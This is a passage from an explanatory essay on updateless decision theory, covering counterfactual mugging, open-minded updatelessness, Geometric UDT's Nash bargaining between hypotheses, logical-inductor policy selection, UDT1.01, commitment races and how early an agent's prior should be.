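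He considers a requirement called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies UDT with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit, the agent eventually takes every fact into account. For example, an agent that always chooses by the beliefs it held a year ago pays for 52 weeks in the weekly mugging, loses $5,200 and then stops.

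Under the original prior, that policy is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, and paying for longer is worth more. At the start, the agent would therefore want to bind itself to keep paying, so it fails the test of self-trust. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT passes the test either, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior would probably want to rewrite itself too. A year later, Demski and colleagues sketched the results on self-trust described earlier, which need strong assumptions. He presents Eventual Learning only as a way to show what UDT can fail to do, not as a true requirement of rationality.

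The other way to make learning possible is to keep UDT and restrict the prior, so that no branch can affect the agent's choices in another branch forever. Learning theorists often make a similar assumption, that the environment contains no traps from which an agent can never recover. But a world with a weekly mugger is conceivable, and an agent that assigns it zero probability may be mistaken.

### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

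An agent's prior may also omit possibilities that the agent never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use a game of chicken to examine what an updateless agent should do in this case. A predictor foresees how Alice will respond, then moves first. Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if only the predictor dares, and 0 if only she dares. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare whatever it does. Alice knows only of normal predictors, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0.

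The predictor dares anyway. It now occurs to Alice that there might be crazy predictors, which dare whatever she does. A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had known of this possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. Let c be the prior probability of a crazy predictor. Always daring is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she decides she should have given the two types equal probability, daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

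Open-mindedness corrects Alice's list of hypotheses, but it is not the same as updating, because she still chooses by the prior. If she settles on 5 per cent for c, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares, even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against that policy and she can see that she is about to crash. She is in the same position as an agent that takes the Left box when there is a bomb in it.

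Macé and colleagues acknowledge that the repair leaves Alice open to exploitation. If she would swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can dare in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1 against it instead of 0. An alternative rule prevents this by making her keep her old policy whenever revising it would expose her to exploitation. She then always dares, which leaves her 5 worse off under her revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept the exploitation.

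They also leave open how Alice should arrive at the new prior. One popular proposal preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Critics add that thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to change those ratios.

Adding hypotheses won't remove Lizard World from a prior that already contains it. Demski therefore wants the agent to be able to revise its prior as it learns which prior it ought to have, and not just by adding hypotheses. He imagines designers who want an AI to choose using the human prior, but who have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe by human standards. If the AI can work out which candidate is right, the designers will want it to do so and act on the answer rather than keep giving each an even chance. Demski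 thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

This proposal needs a standard for priors other than accuracy. After the coin lands tails, the most accurate prior is the one that assigned probability 1 to tails, and an agent that adopted it would never pay. Demski suggests that a coin counts as fair if its toss fits naturally into a long series of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no pattern the agent can exploit. That standard depends on the agent's abilities, and it is not obvious how to apply it to lizards.

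### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski offers a more definite proposal. In his example, an AI's designers know that humans value either rainbows or puppies, and think the two equally likely. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will find out which one humans value within seconds of being switched on.

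| Policy | Humans care only about their own world | Humans care about both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to learn what humans value and make it. The last column is for values that Demski calls "nosy neighbors", because they also apply to worlds where humans value something else. If humans value puppies in this way, they value a puppy in the world where humans love rainbows as much as one in their own. UDT then always makes rainbows, which are slightly more productive, even if humans turn out to love puppies.

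Demski instead treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, an updateful policy takes effect, under which each hypothesis gains control as the evidence comes to favour it. Call this fallback π₀. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses h, of the gains

E[U | h, π] − E[U | h, π₀]

This is the Nash bargaining solution. *Unpacking geometric rationality* explains that maximising a product is equivalent to maximising a geometric mean, hence "geometric" in the name. Each hypothesis must get at least its fallback payoff, which excludes the all-rainbow policy. With the payoffs in the table, there is nothing to trade, and the AI makes what humans value.

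With different payoffs, both hypotheses could gain from a trade. Suppose the rainbow world could produce 300 units' worth of puppies instead of 100 of rainbows, and the puppy world could produce 300 of rainbows instead of 90 of puppies. If each world produced what the other hypothesis values, both hypotheses would get 300, for gains of 200 and 210.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that making only rainbows was the right answer all along, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and there is no point in finding out which world one is in if neither set of values depends on it. Demski replied that his method does better by people's true values, whatever those are. This is true compared with the fallback, since the bargain never leaves anyone worse off than that. It isn't true compared with making only rainbows. The bargain insures people against having their true values ignored,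 but those who do value rainbows get only 100 from it, while they would get 200 if only rainbows were made.

In his earlier essay, Demski applied bargaining to the weekly mugging. An agent has $500, the predictor will visit five times, and the bargain between the heads and tails branches maximises the product of their final wealth.

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
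|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then stop, which may be close to what many people feel. But this result assumes that each branch gets nothing if the talks fail. If each would instead keep its $500, the tails branch can only lose by paying and has no reason to agree. Under *Geometric UDT*, where the fallback is updateful, the agent would therefore refuse even the first payment if heads and tails were separate parties. If one party represented both, the agent would pay every time, as in ordinary UDT. Someone still has to decide who the parties are, and that decision now settles much of what the choice of prior settled before.

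The method also has a technical problem when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so at least one factor, and therefore the whole product, is zero under every permitted policy. The method then can't distinguish a good bargain from no bargain, even when the bargain would improve the outcome under every other hypothesis. Demski expects such pairs to be common in broad sets of hypotheses, and suggests requiring agreement only from a winning coalition.

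### Letting an early stage of reasoning choose

Another approach takes the prior from an early stage in the agent's thinking. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs. An agent that can run the inductor for n steps first stops at a much earlier step, f(n), and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy for using the beliefs it will have at step n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after about 20.

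In the π version of counterfactual mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by step f(n). The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Such an agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box, and then taking both boxes looks better. But the predictor can foresee this by general reasoning and leave the box empty. At the early stage, the agent doesn't yet know what is in the box, but it can tell that a policy of one-boxing leads to a full box, so it selects that policy.

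Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because the result depends on f and the theory gives no way to choose it. If the agent selects its policy at too early a stage, its beliefs are chaotic and it picks a silly policy, but if the stage is too late, it already knows the digit.

He is also fairly sure that one problem defeats the method for every f. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of the random experiments it needs for learning. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. Suppose the early stage had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then never select crossing, so the agent would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. If such a proof existed, its conclusion would therefore be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, an agent that can follow this argument can turn it into an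 actual proof that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put.

### Observations that an agent can't plan for

UDT1.01, by a researcher writing as Diffractor, starts from the fact that an agent can't plan a response to everything it will learn. It can plan for a forecast of rain or a coin landing tails, because it can list these in advance. But to compare plans, it must estimate how well each would do, and it also learns and reacts to these estimates. If it tried to plan for them too, it would need further estimates to compare the larger plans.

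Even without this, the number of situations an agent may be in doubles with each yes-or-no observation, reaching 1,024 after ten. Listing how the agent's response in each situation affects what happens in every other would take about a million entries.

UDT1.01 therefore leaves part of the choice until the agent is in the situation. The agent estimates the effects of each available action and shifts towards the one with the best total, but it doesn't judge all the effects by its current beliefs:

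- For effects on its future, it uses what it believes now.
- For effects on how likely it was to get into this situation, it uses the beliefs it had when that was still undecided.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its latest earlier self that didn't know which branch it would be in.

A correction also applies when the earlier self expected the later one to misjudge the effects. In counterfactual mugging, the agent judges how paying affects the heads branch using its beliefs from just before the toss, so it pays. It can use everything it had learned by then, rather than going back to a state of near-total ignorance. If the effects on its future turn out to be far larger than its earlier self expected, they can outweigh the rest.

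The results that support UDT1.01 depend on strong assumptions, and Diffractor couldn't make it work with a logical inductor supplying the beliefs. It does specify how far back to go more definitely than the other repairs do, since the distance varies with the effect in question. In the weekly mugging, though, the agent's latest self that didn't know the result is always the one from before the toss, so the rule alone gives the agent no reason to stop paying.

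### The value of information and the value of ignoring it

The philosophical case for updating is that free information can't hurt an agent in an ordinary problem. If the agent chooses after seeing x, its expected payoff is the average of the best payoffs for each x, and this is never less than the best average payoff it could get from a single action:

E[max over a of U(x, a)] ≥ max over a of E[U(x, a)]

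An updateless agent gets the same benefit, as in the umbrella case. The inequality doesn't cover problems where an agent's response to one value of x affects what happens when x has a different value. In those problems, being able to respond to information can leave an agent worse off, as it does for an updateful agent facing transparent boxes.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a fundamental trade-off between the two. Suppose a quiz pays $1,000 for a correct answer about the digit of π. An agent that uses the digit wins $1,000, and one that has to guess wins $500 on average. In the mugging, ignoring the digit is worth $4,950 under the prior. An agent that foresaw both situations could have a policy of using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it in the mugging. But it can't foresee every situation in which the digit might matter, so it needs a general rule about which information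 to act on. Other agents can exploit an agent whose rule depends on everything it learns, as they can any updateful agent, but a rule chosen without that knowledge may be a bad one.

Adding stages doesn't remove the trade-off. A commenter on Demski's 2017 post suggested that an earlier stage could decide how to use the early stage. Soto answered that this protects more against learning too much, but also leaves more decisions to a very early stage with silly beliefs. He thinks no solution works for every prior, although some compromises may work well in our world.

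The trade-off is less troubling for someone who expects few digit-of-π muggings and many quizzes. Soto worries that bargaining between agents that can predict each other often has the same structure as the mugging.

### Committing before the others do

In a commitment race, each agent gains by fixing a policy before it learns about the others. Suppose two drivers play chicken. Each gets 0 for driving straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, and −10 in a crash.

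Now suppose each driver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has already committed, and expects to have to swerve if it waits. Committing at once loses 0.5 on average and waiting loses 1, so both commit and crash. If they had put the chance above 10 per cent, both would have waited. Each driver chose correctly given its prior, but they crashed because their priors were wrong about each other.

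Each driver has a reason not to find out more, even though more information would have helped. A driver that discovers the other has committed will want to swerve, which gives the other more reason to commit if it can predict this. Thinking about what the other driver is likely to do can have the same effect, since a good enough guess serves as an observation. The drivers are therefore racing to stop thinking first as much as to act first. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this as an unsolved problem and says it is unclear how to make the obvious remedy, updatelessness about logic, work.

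A driver could also adopt a policy that makes bullying unprofitable. If the two drivers let a fair coin decide who swerves, each loses 0.5 on average. If a driver responds to a committed opponent by driving straight slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, the opponent loses more than 0.5 on average and would have done better to agree to the coin. This deters only opponents that look ahead. Against an opponent that committed without doing so, the policy just adds a small risk of a crash. It can also fail when two drivers disagree about what is fair, because each may punish the other for what it sees as bullying.

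Open-mindedness was partly meant to reduce the pressure to commit early, since an agent that can revise its prior later has less reason to worry about missing something. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay that introduced commitment races, doubts that it solves the problem. In the comments on *Open minded updatelessness*, he describes agents that commit to crazy strategies so that others will become aware of them, revise their priors and give in. The race then continues as agents try to influence what others become aware of. The reply in the post's defense was that an agent that had known of the crazy strategies from the start would also have wanted to give in, so nobody is worse off than under full awareness. Kokotajlo responded that the same is true of anyone who gives in to ordinary threats. He found it plausible that ignoring empirical evidence, though not logical evidence, makes the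 races somewhat less severe.

### How far back to go

Wyeth spent a week asking researchers who work on UDT how early the prior should be, and found no agreement (*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, 2025). On the most demanding answer, the prior predates the agent, because someone may have examined the agent's code when deciding whether to build it. In an example from Demski's 2017 post, a creator wants flowers planted and will run an agent only if the creator can foresee that the agent will plant them. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never existing. An updateless agent can see a reason to plant the flowers only if it chooses from a standpoint at which it doesn't yet know that it exists.

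Wyeth objects that an agent at that standpoint would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. In his view, a prior that doesn't capture something about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. He thinks that agents with reasonable priors who update will tend to agree eventually, so their early mistakes matter less and less, while updateless agents keep theirs. An agent that is also updateless about logic could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

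Wyeth would rather have an agent follow Son of EDT, choosing its commitments using everything it knows now, and he accepts that it may act oddly around the time of its creation. But his proposal has part of the same problem, because a new agent that is free to rewrite itself may make its commitments at once, when its beliefs are as uninformed as the prior he objects to. He answers that nobody should let a new agent do this unless they can undo the changes and restart it.

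A very early standpoint also raises a problem about values. To rank policies, the chooser needs a utility function as well as a prior, and people learn what they care about much as they learn other things. Someone who loves music might have come to love chess if she had grown up in another family. If she goes back to a point when both were possible, she doesn't know which of them her policy should promote. She could combine her earlier beliefs with her present love of music, but then she is treating one product of her upbringing as fixed and setting the others aside.

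Alternatively, she could choose a policy that serves whichever values she turns out to have. She would then have to weigh an hour of music for one possible self against an hour of chess for another, with no agreed scale for comparing them. Demski's table has the same weakness. If we measured the value of puppies in units half as large, the puppy figures would double, and UDT would fill both worlds with puppies instead of rainbows. Nash bargaining avoids this particular problem, because multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy gives the largest product.

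A less remote standpoint lets her keep her values, but she has to decide which facts to set aside along with the coin toss. She can only decide this now, using what she already knows and wants.
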